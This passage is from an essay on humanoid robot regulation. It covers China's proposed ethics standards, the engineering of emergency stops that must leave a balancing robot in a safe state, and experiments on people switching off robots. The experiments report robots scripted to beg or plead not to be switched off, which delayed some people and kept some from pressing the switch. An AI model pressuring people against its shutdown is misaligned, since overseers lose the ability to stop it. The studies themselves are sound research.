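China has started to turn the idea of lifelike robots that disclose what they are into regulation. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the public comment period as 3 to 9 December. The ministry was consulting on a plan to draft the standard, and the plan binds nobody. *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (ABC Color, 2026) puts the time allowed for drafting at 18 months, so the text would be due around June 2028 if that period began when the comments closed.

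The plan allows for humanoids working in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services, but limits how they behave. A robot would have to keep indicating that it is a robot, get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and let the user turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Makers would have to restrict "excessive emotional companionship", and their robots could not lead users into emotional dependence. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter, an idea similar to the register that the British group considered in 2010.

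News outlets disagree about the identity reminder. ABC Color says the robot reveals what it is when someone switches it on, while Eastern Eye adds periodic reminders afterwards. Xinhua's Chinese wording calls for a continuing indication while the robot is on, and Global Times interprets it the same way. The difference matters in a care home, where a resident may meet the robot hours after a nurse has started it. A continuing indication could be a lit badge or a repeated announcement, but a resident with dementia might overlook the badge or be upset by the announcement.

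The ministry's reasons resemble those of the plain-machine camp. It sees "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to human dignity (quoted in Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). According to Eastern Eye, it also does not want basic companionship services put behind paywalls. That would address part of the problem in the British group's example of a toy whose maker charges the family for the toy's supposed needs. Yet the ministry proposes to regulate what humanoids say and do without requiring them to look less human.

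Three humanoid manufacturers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the standard. They know a great deal about what a robot's software can do, but they also sell products that a strict standard would restrict.

### A switch that leaves the robot running

Turning off the emotional mode might make a robot's voice more neutral, but it would not stop the robot. A humanoid walking towards a toddler would keep walking. The control is easy to mistake for an off switch, and Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* describes it as a "kill switch". Eastern Eye reports that the control may be physical or digital, so it might be an item in a phone app, which would be unsuitable for an emergency stop. Rules on halting dangerous motion would fit better in two of the other eight planned standards, those on electrical and mechanical safety.

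It is also unclear what the control would turn off. Xinhua's summary mentions an emotional mode without defining it. The mode might include the robot's attempts to read the user's mood, its affectionate replies, its facial expressions or all of these. The robot would still have silicone skin and a human face with the mode off.

A larger weakness of the off switch is that the user has to want to press it. Someone who has come to rely on the robot for company won't, and the person who turns it off because its affection is tiresome was in little danger of dependence. The ban on encouraging dependence doesn't need the user to act, so it would have to protect the people at greatest risk, but compliance with it is much harder to check than the presence of a button.

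The consent rule has a similar limit. It is clear enough for a competent adult, but a care robot that helps to wash a confused patient raises the old question of who can consent for him, which pressing a button on the robot doesn't answer. Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, singled out the rule as noteworthy because physical intimacy has hardly figured in people's everyday dealings with AI so far.

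### The science ministry's guidelines

On 30 November 2026, two days before the MIIT announcement, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to 温's Xinhua report, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), the guidelines say robots must always remain under human supervision and under control that can halt them, and people must be able to pause, adjust or end what the robots are doing.

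The guidelines go a little further on appearance than the industry ministry's plan. They require robots to carry an easily recognised mark of their identity, and forbid them to hide that they are not human or deliberately imitate a human identity in a way that leads to mistakes. Like the European Parliament's licence, these rules are aimed at confusion, so a conspicuous mark could satisfy them, at least where people can see and understand it.

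For robots meant for long-term companionship, developers must assess how attached users may become and how hard they may find it to leave, and must provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. That last rule is probably the most practical in either document, because engineers write down what they train software to maximise, and an inspector can ask about that more easily than she can measure a user's dependence.

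The guidelines also require developers to repeat the risk assessment after a major technical change or when the robot's use changes, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. They therefore address identity, human control and changes to the intended setup in some form, but they rely on developers to notice such changes and don't require the robot to shut itself down.

### The U1

Five months earlier, on 30 June 2026, UBTech had launched the U1 in Shenzhen, a very lifelike robot sold in male and female versions with silicone skin and realistic hair. UBTech (2026) reports a starting price of 119,800 yuan, roughly 17,000 dollars, and 13,361 orders by the day of the launch. Buyers could reserve one with a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, so the order count is better evidence of interest than of sales. The company also says the robot recognises more than 20 emotional states with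 over 90 percent accuracy. ETV Bharat's *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Series To Bring Companion Robots Into Homes* (2026) cautions that nobody had independently verified this in real use.

The argument that a human shape suits human buildings does little to support the U1. The robot can sit, stand and walk on flat indoor floors, but it isn't made for stairs, uneven ground or housework, according to Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*. UBTech deliberately limited it to conversation and companionship. By Brooks's rule that a robot's appearance makes a promise, people would expect much more from a body 183 cm tall with two hands. The U1 has a human form because of how it makes the user feel, so its defence has to rest on the value of companionship and on honest disclosure.

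UBTech itself makes the first of these claims, presenting companion robots as a new way to support mental well-being, and has promised to donate 100 of them in 2026. The company did not present a controlled trial like Paro's with its launch announcement. Paro's results are weak evidence for an adult-sized robot that talks and remembers, because Paro is a furry robotic seal that responds to stroking.

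The proposed standard would require the U1 to keep indicating that it is a robot and to let its owner turn off the emotional mode. Turning it off would remove much of what the owner had paid for, so the control might be a useful test of UBTech's claims. But if most owners left the mode on, that alone wouldn't show whether they were content or dependent.

Disclosure helps least when a robot is made to resemble a particular person. ETV Bharat reports that UBTech may do this for some of the donated robots by reconstructing a person's face in three dimensions and copying the voice. A widow who ordered a robot with her husband's face would already know it was a robot, so she would learn nothing from a reminder. Whether the robot was good for her would depend on how it affected her grief over the following months.

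## The engineers' case: a stop must end in a safe state

Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with protective systems and how they fail, judge a stop by the condition it leaves the robot in. People who argue about faces, labels and switches mostly assume that a robot is safe once somebody has stopped it. But an arm can halt with a worker's hand pinned under it, and the worker stays trapped even though the stop worked electrically.

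ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, puts this view into two requirements. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires hazardous movements to stop "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". It also requires designers to make sure that nobody needs to consider the effects before deciding to press the button. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller may have only half a second to act, so the designer must already have worked out whether the load will drop. Most of the engineers' case follows from these two requirements, and so does their difficulty with humanoids.

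### From the button to the brakes

On a factory arm, the red stop button and the parts it triggers are mostly simple hardware. During normal operation, current flows through closed contacts inside the button, and pressing the button opens them. An older edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* requires "direct opening action", which means that the plunger itself forces the contacts apart rather than relying on a spring, so contacts that have stuck together should still separate. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so it has the same effect as pressing the button.

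A typical stop button has two sets of contacts, each with its own wire to a safety controller, a computer that runs the stop logic separately from the program that moves the arm. The controller compares the two signals. If only one circuit opens, something has broken, so the controller stops the arm and blocks a restart until someone has dealt with the fault. This means a single bad wire can't disable the stop or go undetected for long.

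The controller then removes the motors' torque. Traditionally, it releases two contactors (heavy-duty relays) wired in series in the motors' supply, so either can cut the power if the other has welded shut. Newer drives often block the electronic pulses that make a motor turn, which removes the torque without disconnecting the supply. ABB's IRC5 controller cuts power in the drive units, according to the product manual in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The controller also has separate inputs for protective stops, where installers connect sensors that detect people.

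A robot arm would sag under its own weight if its motors stopped producing torque. Springs therefore press brakes onto the joints, and electromagnets hold the brakes off only while they have current, so the brakes engage when the arm loses power.

The button latches in the pressed position. The older edition allowed a reset only where someone had triggered the stop, which makes the person releasing the button more likely to see why a colleague pressed it. Under the 2015 edition, the instructions should include inspecting the machine before resetting it.

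An emergency stop seldom cuts all power. A magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, may have to stay on, or the workpiece would fly off. The stop also mustn't disable fire suppression or the means of freeing a trapped person.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or brakes to rest with nothing controlling how it slows down. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until they have brought the machine to rest, then lose it. In a category 2 stop, the motors keep their power during and after the stop.

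Category 0 is not always the safest stop. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time without power, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. An arm moving fast with a full gripper may throw its load if the brakes engage suddenly. The designer therefore chooses between categories 0 and 1 based on a risk assessment, and an emergency stop may use either.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, rules out category 2 stops for any shutdown in a dangerous situation and allows them only for changing operating modes. A category 2 stop carries the same risk as a software pause.

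Standards allow a robot arm to stay powered while halted in front of a person, but under stricter conditions. The arm can hold its position while a worker loads a part by hand, as long as a safety function checks that it stays still and cuts the power if it moves. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the American version of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 renames this halt from "safety-rated monitored stop" to "monitored standstill". The powered halt is acceptable because the safety function can cut the power, and an arm with brakes can safely lose power at any moment.

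### How often the chain may fail

The chain from button to brakes can also fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades such chains in five performance levels, from a to e. Each level limits the average hourly probability of a dangerous failure, meaning a fault that would keep the chain from stopping the machine on request. The limit is one in 10,000 at level a and one in ten million at level e.

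A machine running day and night at the highest failure rate level e allows would have a dangerous failure about once in 1,100 years, but a company with 10,000 such machines would have almost nine a year. Not all of these failures would hurt somebody, since a person would also have to need the stop while it was broken.

These failures are too rare to test for, so engineers calculate how often they occur. They start from how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously and the share of such faults that the chain detects by itself. They also consider whether the channels are duplicated and how well both would survive a common cause of failure, such as water in the cabinet. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a worked example from Siemens. In it, the button and its wiring account for 0.9 dangerous failures per billion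 hours, the controller for 5.0 and the two contactors for 1.45. The total of about 7.4 is less than a tenth of the ceiling for level e.

Under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, the total for the same equipment is 12.4 and the contactors look five times worse. Both totals earn the top rating, so the difference has no practical effect here, but it shows that the figures depend on modelling conventions as well as hardware.

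The calculation also assumes that the machine is safe once the contactors have opened. This is close enough to true for an arm with brakes that engineers rarely had to mention it.

### Why the button is a supplement

Even a level e emergency stop chain does nothing until somebody presses the button, so ISO 13850, like the European and Japanese rules, allows the emergency stop only as a supplement to other protection. The standard calls it a "complementary protective measure". ISO (1996) already described it as a "backup measure", for example for when something else has failed.

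A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across an opening. It stops the machine when anything interrupts a beam, even if nobody is paying attention.

The button also doesn't protect a technician who presses it and then climbs into the machine. The 2015 edition notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as a measure against unexpected start-up. A colleague could release the button, so the technician needs to lock the power off and keep the key.

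### When losing power is the danger

Ding and his co-authors call a machine "fail-passive" if it becomes safe by losing power. It then stays safe without energy or computation. The arm with spring-loaded brakes and the hospital's delivery cabinet are both fail-passive. A walking humanoid isn't, because its safe state is standing upright under power.

The heaviest humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished. If an 80 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 630 joules, as much energy as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from more than 6 metres.

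Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously injured or killed someone. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids work close to people yet. At an auto-parts factory, humanoids made by the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

A humanoid with an ordinary category 0 stop breaks both requirements from ISO 13850. The stop creates a new hazard, and anyone who wants to press the button responsibly must first consider whether the robot is in mid-stride, which way it will fall, and who is standing there.

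A controlled halt avoids the power cut, but while stopping an arm harder generally stops it sooner, stopping a humanoid too abruptly can itself knock it off balance. The stop button also takes longer to work at some points in the stride than at others, because a robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, whereas one with a foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

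### A humanoid behind a light curtain

In August 2026, Ding and three colleagues at Siemens in Princeton published the feasibility study that contains the worked example. To find out which part of a humanoid's stop nobody can certify, they built everything else from certified components and looked at what was left. Siemens sells much of this equipment, so it has an interest in showing that its part of the chain is sound, though Ding and colleagues are frank about the rest.

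The robot, a fairly small humanoid called the Unitree G1, walked between two stations along a conveyor and moved a one-inch cube. Its cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The safety function starts when anything, including the robot itself, interrupts the light curtain or when somebody presses the emergency stop. The robot must then halt and reach a stable, balanced standing position. It must not move again until an operator has cleared the opening or released the button and confirmed this on a control screen. The light curtain provides the main protection and the button supplements it, as ISO 13850 requires.

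Up to the safety controller, the chain resembles the one on a factory arm. A factory would then run a wire from the controller to the contactors, but this cell has none. Its controller sends the stop command over industrial Wi-Fi using PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit so that the receiver can detect lost or damaged messages. A software controller on the robot's own Linux computer receives the command and passes it to the balancing program, which makes the robot stop and stand still.

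The time limit works as a watchdog timer, so lost communication also makes the robot halt and stand.

Ding and colleagues drew up a time budget for the whole chain from data sheets, settings and measurements:

| Stage | Time | Established methods can certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms | Yes |
| Safety input reads the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Yes |
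| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms (time limit up to 192 ms) | Yes |
| Robot's computer processes the command | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms | No |

They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the relevant standard assumes, would cover almost 1.8 metres. The total uses the measured wireless delay, and would be nearly 1.3 seconds with the full time limit instead. In both cases, the robot itself, which nobody can certify, accounts for most of the time.

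### What the trials showed

The study reports one kind of stop test, the loss of communication. The team broke the connection three times in each of four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and didn't topple.

This is a good sign, especially because the four faults arise in different places, but 12 trials is a very small sample. A robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still have about a 7 percent chance of getting through all 12 without a fall. No laboratory could run enough trials to demonstrate a failure rate close to the level e ceiling, so the certified parts rely on calculation.

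The team planned eight scenarios with 20 to 30 trials each, including a person entering while the robot walks and someone pressing the emergency stop mid-walk. They measured how long the robot takes to stand still, but left the scenarios' reliability results, stopping distances and false trips to a follow-up study. So there is no published success rate yet for an intrusion or a press of the button, the two events the safety function exists for.

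### What stays outside the certified argument

Ding and colleagues call the leftover problem the "fail-passive gap". In the Siemens example, two contactors turn the stop command into a safe state, and engineers can calculate how often they fail. In the humanoid cell, a balancing program does this instead, but its developer has published no failure rate for it, and no standard gives a method for calculating one. Without that figure, the whole chain has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

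The computer on the robot is an ordinary one without a safety rating, so even its receipt of the stop command isn't certified. Putting a standard industrial controller on the robot helps by making the hand-over to the balancing program tidy and easy to locate, but the authors say it doesn't close this gap in certification. They also fitted a laser-based obstacle stop but left it out of the safety argument, because they had not established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the rest. The Siemens failure rates come from the worked example, and nobody has recalculated them for this cell.

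Unlike an arm with its brakes on, the robot also needs its balancing program to keep working after the stop. A software fault or a hard push could make it fall minutes later, while someone is leaning into the cell to fetch the cube.

The stop category is also unsettled. Ding and colleagues tentatively suggest that the halt resembles category 1. But a category 1 stop ends with the power off, and this robot stays standing under power. That fits category 2 better, although an emergency stop is not allowed to use category 2. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on whether and when the power finally goes off. A robot that sat down or knelt before switching off its motors would fit category 1 better, but it would keep moving for several more seconds near the person who pressed the button.

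Monitored standstill doesn't easily solve the problem either. If a monitored arm moves when it shouldn't, the safety function cuts its power, and the humanoid would then fall.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

Other researchers have worked on the stop itself. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from a fixed fallback program that brings a G1 to a stand with both feet on the ground. Whether the program succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when it takes over. For a state x (the robot's posture, speed and so on), they define

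V(x) is the probability that the fallback program, starting from x, reaches the standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint.

A designer chooses a threshold α, say 0.95, and the robot counts as stoppable while V(x) is at least α. A higher threshold prevents more falls but interrupts more work.

Nobody can compute V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the team estimates it. They replay recorded states in a simulator, trigger the fallback program from each and train a neural network on the outcomes. Most states are easy, so they concentrate on the ones where the network's predictions are wrong. The finished monitor is a self-disabling trigger that can stop the robot before it enters a state from which it couldn't stop safely.

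Three of the engineers behind this monitor also worked on the Siemens study, so the two papers are not independent. The Siemens paper still cautions that the monitor's confidence estimate is not a guarantee that anyone could certify.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, added a decision for cases where the robot can't stay standing. Their system makes two estimates of whether a G1 can still stop upright. If both have been favourable for the last five readings (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stand. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping. The motors then resist movement without holding a pose, which should make the fall less violent than it would be with no resistance.

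In simulation, the stopping program succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts that began from human movements it had not seen in training. This is impressive for a learned controller but far below what factories expect of a safety function. At that success rate, a robot that stopped once a day would fall about once a month.

The decision step makes mistakes in both directions. In a test on familiar kinds of movement, it approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9 percent. It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, about one in ten. On unfamiliar movements, a classifier that required both estimates to agree still approved 18.5 percent of the stops that failed. The paper treats wrongly approved stops as the dangerous error. But a needless fall is also dangerous for a child standing beside the robot, and the system has no information about who is nearby.

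The team also ran 150 attempts on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements. They counted 28 failures for the hardest movement and between one and three for each of the others. These results are hard to rely on because the paper lists one failure in 30 for the second-hardest movement but elsewhere gives a failure rate of 50 percent. The researchers also had no record of the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the output of the same estimators they were testing.

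### Folding up, or cutting the battery

Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different plan for its two-legged 4NE1, which weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if, for instance, a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition.

This deals with a case that balanced standing can't, because a robot with a failed knee may be unable to stay up. A robot that folds downwards also endangers a smaller area than one that topples at full length, though 80 kg still comes down on anything directly underneath. The description comes from the founder, includes no test results, and leaves open whether the legs would fold the same way if the battery failed and the working joints lost power too.

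Engineers can also give a robot two levels of stop. A software stop brings the robot to rest with its motors on, and a second stop disconnects the battery, which works even if the software has crashed. This arrangement suits a wheeled robot. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with a human-like upper body that weighs about 140 kg. The team put it on wheels partly because wheels are more stable on flat floors. A machine like that would stay upright with its battery disconnected, although its arms would need brakes to keep them from dropping.

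On a two-legged robot, cutting the battery causes the fall that the software stop is meant to prevent. Someone then has to choose between the two, which ISO 13850 was supposed to make unnecessary. It would probably be best to connect the public red button to the software stop and keep the battery cut for trained staff, who could support the robot with a hoist first. But the software stop needs a working computer, and a faulty computer is one of the more likely reasons for pressing the button.

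Some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a San Francisco Bay Area company, builds long-armed warehouse robots with the battery and electronics low in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says they won't fall. Buyers who don't need a robot to climb stairs can get most of a humanoid's reach and arm function, and a stop that engineers already know how to certify.

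### Where the rules stand

No published ISO standard covers a balancing robot in a factory. In its case for a new standard, the British standards body BSI explained that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of them moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added guidance on cybersecurity and incorporated the rules for robots that work alongside people. According to Ding and colleagues, it still assumes that a robot reaches a safe state by stopping or losing power.

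ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which national bodies are now reviewing. Carole Franklin, who directs robotics standards at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the project won approval in May 2025 and that the standard should be published around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard.

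The draft doesn't cover humanoids in homes or shops, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A remotely steered humanoid can fall on someone just as easily as one that steers itself, so the second exclusion may become awkward if factories use both.

The committee has little settled science to draw on. According to The Robot Report, the IEEE study group on humanoids asked for measures of stability, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

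In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, more than a year before the new standard is due. It requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and allows the stop to trigger necessary protective movements. A humanoid's last balancing step could arguably count as such a movement. The rule that no moving part may fall when the power fails is harder to satisfy, because the whole robot could fall. Until a suitable standard exists, manufacturers will have to argue for each product that it complies.

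Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest duties. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is almost word for word the engineers' criterion, but the clause doesn't mention passers-by.

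The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for some uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Whether Article 14 binds a robot's maker depends on whether the robot's AI counts as high-risk and on how lawmakers divide the subject between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

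## Does a machine-like look stop people treating robots as alive?

Even a well-engineered off switch is of little use if people feel too sorry for the robot to press it. Supporters of plain machines expect a machine-like appearance to prevent this pity and the other harms of attachment. Psychologists have tested parts of this expectation since at least 2007. Their experiments suggest that a robot's speech and movement have a large effect. The effect of its body is much less certain, because the experiments on switching robots off did not vary the body.

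People can treat a robot as alive in weaker and stronger ways. They may say that it "died", feel sad when it stops, or leave it running after being told they can turn it off. For safety, their actions matter more than their feelings, and their words matter least because people also say that a phone has died.

### Measuring how human a robot looks

Researchers at Brown University developed a measure of human-likeness called the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT. According to Communications of the ACM, they collected photographs of 200 robots and asked 98 people to rate how human each one looked. More than 1,000 others noted which of 18 features, such as eyebrows, fingers or wheels, each robot had. The team worked out a formula that predicts a robot's human-likeness from its features, on a scale from 0 to 100.

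A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises that to 30.1. Nao, a doll-sized robot with two legs, scores 45.9. The tabletop assistant Jibo, which dances and has no limbs, scores 1.4. The Geminoid, an android that the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built as his double, has the highest score, 92.6.

The roboticist Tony Belpaeme objects that the raters saw only photographs cut out against a white background, which don't show how a robot moves or how big it is. Ishiguro also thinks a proper measure would have to include how robots interact with people.

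Robots with the same score can also look human in different ways. A talk abstract on Robohub (2018) divides human-likeness into body and limbs, facial features, and surface details such as skin and eyelashes. China's substation humanoids need the human-like body and limbs, while UBTech's U1 has all three kinds of feature. A rule against human-like robots would have to specify which features it covered. ABOT measures only resemblance to people, so a robotic seal could get a low score and still be lifelike.

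Looking human is different from seeming to have a mind, so researchers at TU Berlin asked 300 people to judge pictures of all 251 robots now in the database on their capacity to act and plan and their capacity to sense and feel. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *RoSIP*) present another project, ABOT 2.0, on the social abilities people expect of a robot based on its looks.

In laboratory experiments, researchers often use the Godspeed questionnaires. Participants rate a robot from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposite words, such as "unpleasant" and "pleasant". One of the questionnaires measures animacy, or how alive the robot seems.

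### Switching off a robot that talks

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues timed how long people took to switch off a robot they had just played a game with. The robot, an iCat, was 38 cm tall and had a movable face. Each participant spent eight minutes solving a colour puzzle with it. The robot made clever suggestions to some people and stupid ones to others. It also either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

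The experimenter then told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off with a dial. The instructions had warned that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The iCat immediately begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, taking an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds with the stupid, disagreeable one. The four groups had only 8 to 11 members each, and Bartneck and his co-authors advise great care with the results. The times include the time people spent listening to the robot beg. Participants also believed they were permanently destroying something, unlike someone who presses an emergency stop.

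Every iCat begged, so the experiment couldn't show what effect the begging had. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested that effect in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week and answering questions. Nao chatted with some participants about its birthday and said it had eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with the others it only recorded their answers and moved on.

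A voice over the loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao pleaded with about half of them to leave it on and said it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea (30 percent) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (2 percent). Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Some reasons were more ordinary, such as being afraid of doing something wrong, which two people mentioned. Whether Nao had been chatty made no significant difference to the decision.

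The table gives the average times in both experiments.

| Experiment | How the robot behaved | Average time before switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Clever and agreeable, begged | 34.5 s |
| | Clever and disagreeable, begged | 15.3 s |
| | Stupid and agreeable, begged | 17.7 s |
| | Stupid and disagreeable, begged | 11.8 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Chatty, pleaded | 6.2 s |
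| | Chatty, silent at the end | 5.1 s |
| | Businesslike, pleaded | 14.4 s |
| | Businesslike, silent at the end | 4.3 s |

The two sets of times aren't directly comparable. Horstmann and her co-authors started the clock only after the plea ended and stopped it at the first push of the button, which was sensible because half of those who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt. They also left out everyone who kept the robot on, so their averages exclude the most reluctant people.

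The experiments found different effects of friendliness. People were slower to switch off an agreeable iCat, but they switched off a chatty Nao that stayed silent at the end about as quickly as a businesslike one. In the second experiment, people took longest when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded. The researchers think people were surprised and needed time to make sense of it. The standard deviation in that group, a measure of how widely the times were spread, was 15.4 seconds. This is more than the average, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the delay.

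Nao's plea to stay on made no difference to how quickly people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots switched it off. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, which found that people who liked robots were more likely to comply when one asked to stay on. This is a problem for companion robots, since the people who buy them are probably fonder of robots than most.

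Neither experiment resembled an emergency. A participant could spend 15 seconds deciding whether to switch Nao off without anyone getting hurt. Even when the robot was silent, people took four or five seconds, which would be far too slow if a colleague's sleeve were caught in a roller. They might react much faster if they saw someone in danger, and the plea might then have no effect.

### Switching off an industrial arm

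Oberlender and Erel chose a mechanical arm with seven joints and no human features. They asked 40 students to sort screws by size while the arm stood on the table in front of them. After about two minutes, a researcher asked each student to turn the arm off with its power switch to "prevent overheating".

For half the students, the arm's motors all lost power at once, as happens when most robots shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded into itself before losing power. An animator and a specialist in human-robot interaction had designed this movement to look like falling asleep.

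Asked about their experience, 17 of the 20 students who had seen the sudden shutdown used negative words such as "lifeless" or "dying". Only three of the 20 who had seen the arm fold up used such words, and most of the others in that group said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. Oberlender and Erel conclude that all 40 students anthropomorphised the shutdown. That seems too strong, because someone could say "it gently returned to its place" about a garage door, but the difference between the groups is much harder to dismiss.

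The experiment shows that a mechanical shape doesn't stop people from talking about a robot as if it were alive. But this arm moved like a living thing, so the experiment doesn't show that a fully machine-like robot would have the same effect. The arm greeted each student with a nod, leaned towards the screws and looked from the screws to the student as if it were interested. It would probably fail the appearance rule, which covers movement as well as shape. The researchers also didn't time how long students took to press the switch or test a second robot body.

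Folding down gently upset people less than the sudden shutdown, but it creates a problem for designers who want a plain machine. Students who saw the folding movement rated the arm as more alive, at 3.09 out of 5 compared with 2.68 after the sudden shutdown. They also found it more intelligent and perhaps more likeable, though the difference in likeability was only borderline significant statistically.

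Some of the distress may have come from the way this arm collapsed when its motors lost power. One student said it "broke its neck". A factory arm with spring-loaded brakes would have stayed where it was. Nobody has compared the two, but brakes might make a shutdown less upsetting without making the arm seem more alive.

The ordinary off control should trigger the folding movement, because an emergency stop can't be delayed while an arm curls up. People might also find it less disturbing if a humanoid sat or knelt before its power went off than if it collapsed.

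### The same body with different movements

Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues at Apple (2025) varied a robot's movement while keeping its body the same. For *ELEGNT*, they built a desk lamp on a robotic arm and filmed it doing six tasks in two ways. In the functional version, the lamp moved directly to its goal. In the expressive version, it reached the same goal but also tilted its head, faced the user or paused as if hesitating.

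The team describes the difference as a sum. A movement τ has a functional utility F(τ), which depends on whether the robot reaches its goal, and an expressive utility E(τ), which depends on how well the movement conveys intention, attention, attitude or emotion. The robot should maximise

F(τ) + γE(τ),

where γ is the weight the designer gives to expression. With γ = 0, the lamp moves only to get the job done. A regulator who wanted machine-like movement would in effect be asking for a γ close to zero.

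Twenty-one people watched the videos and rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six qualities, including human-likeness, intelligence and their sense of connection with it. The expressive version averaged 56 and the functional version 29. The ratings differed most on whether the lamp seemed to have a character, and several people compared the expressive version to a puppy or a child.

Apple recruited a small sample from within the company. In the music task, the expressive lamp danced while the functional one didn't move at all, so that comparison was partly between movement and stillness. Still, the body was exactly the same in both cases, so it is hard to explain the 27-point difference by anything except the lamp's behavior.

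Setting γ to zero didn't fully remove the effect either. When the functional lamp stretched towards a point it couldn't reach, one viewer said it "seemed to struggle". A 2019 experiment by Erel and her colleagues, which Oberlender and Erel describe, suggests why. Participants were asked to sort the movements of a small ball on a dome by direction alone, but they still associated the movements with willingness or unwillingness to interact, even when this interfered with the task. If people make such associations automatically, telling them that a robot is a machine may not stop them.

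Expressive movement also shows people what a robot is about to do, as when it turns towards an object before reaching for it, and supporters of lifelike robots value such cues. For the practical tasks, though, the expressive lamp scored no better on perceived intelligence, engagement or people's willingness to interact with it. A designer could probably leave out the dancing and keep the cues that warn people of a movement.

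### Voice and conversation

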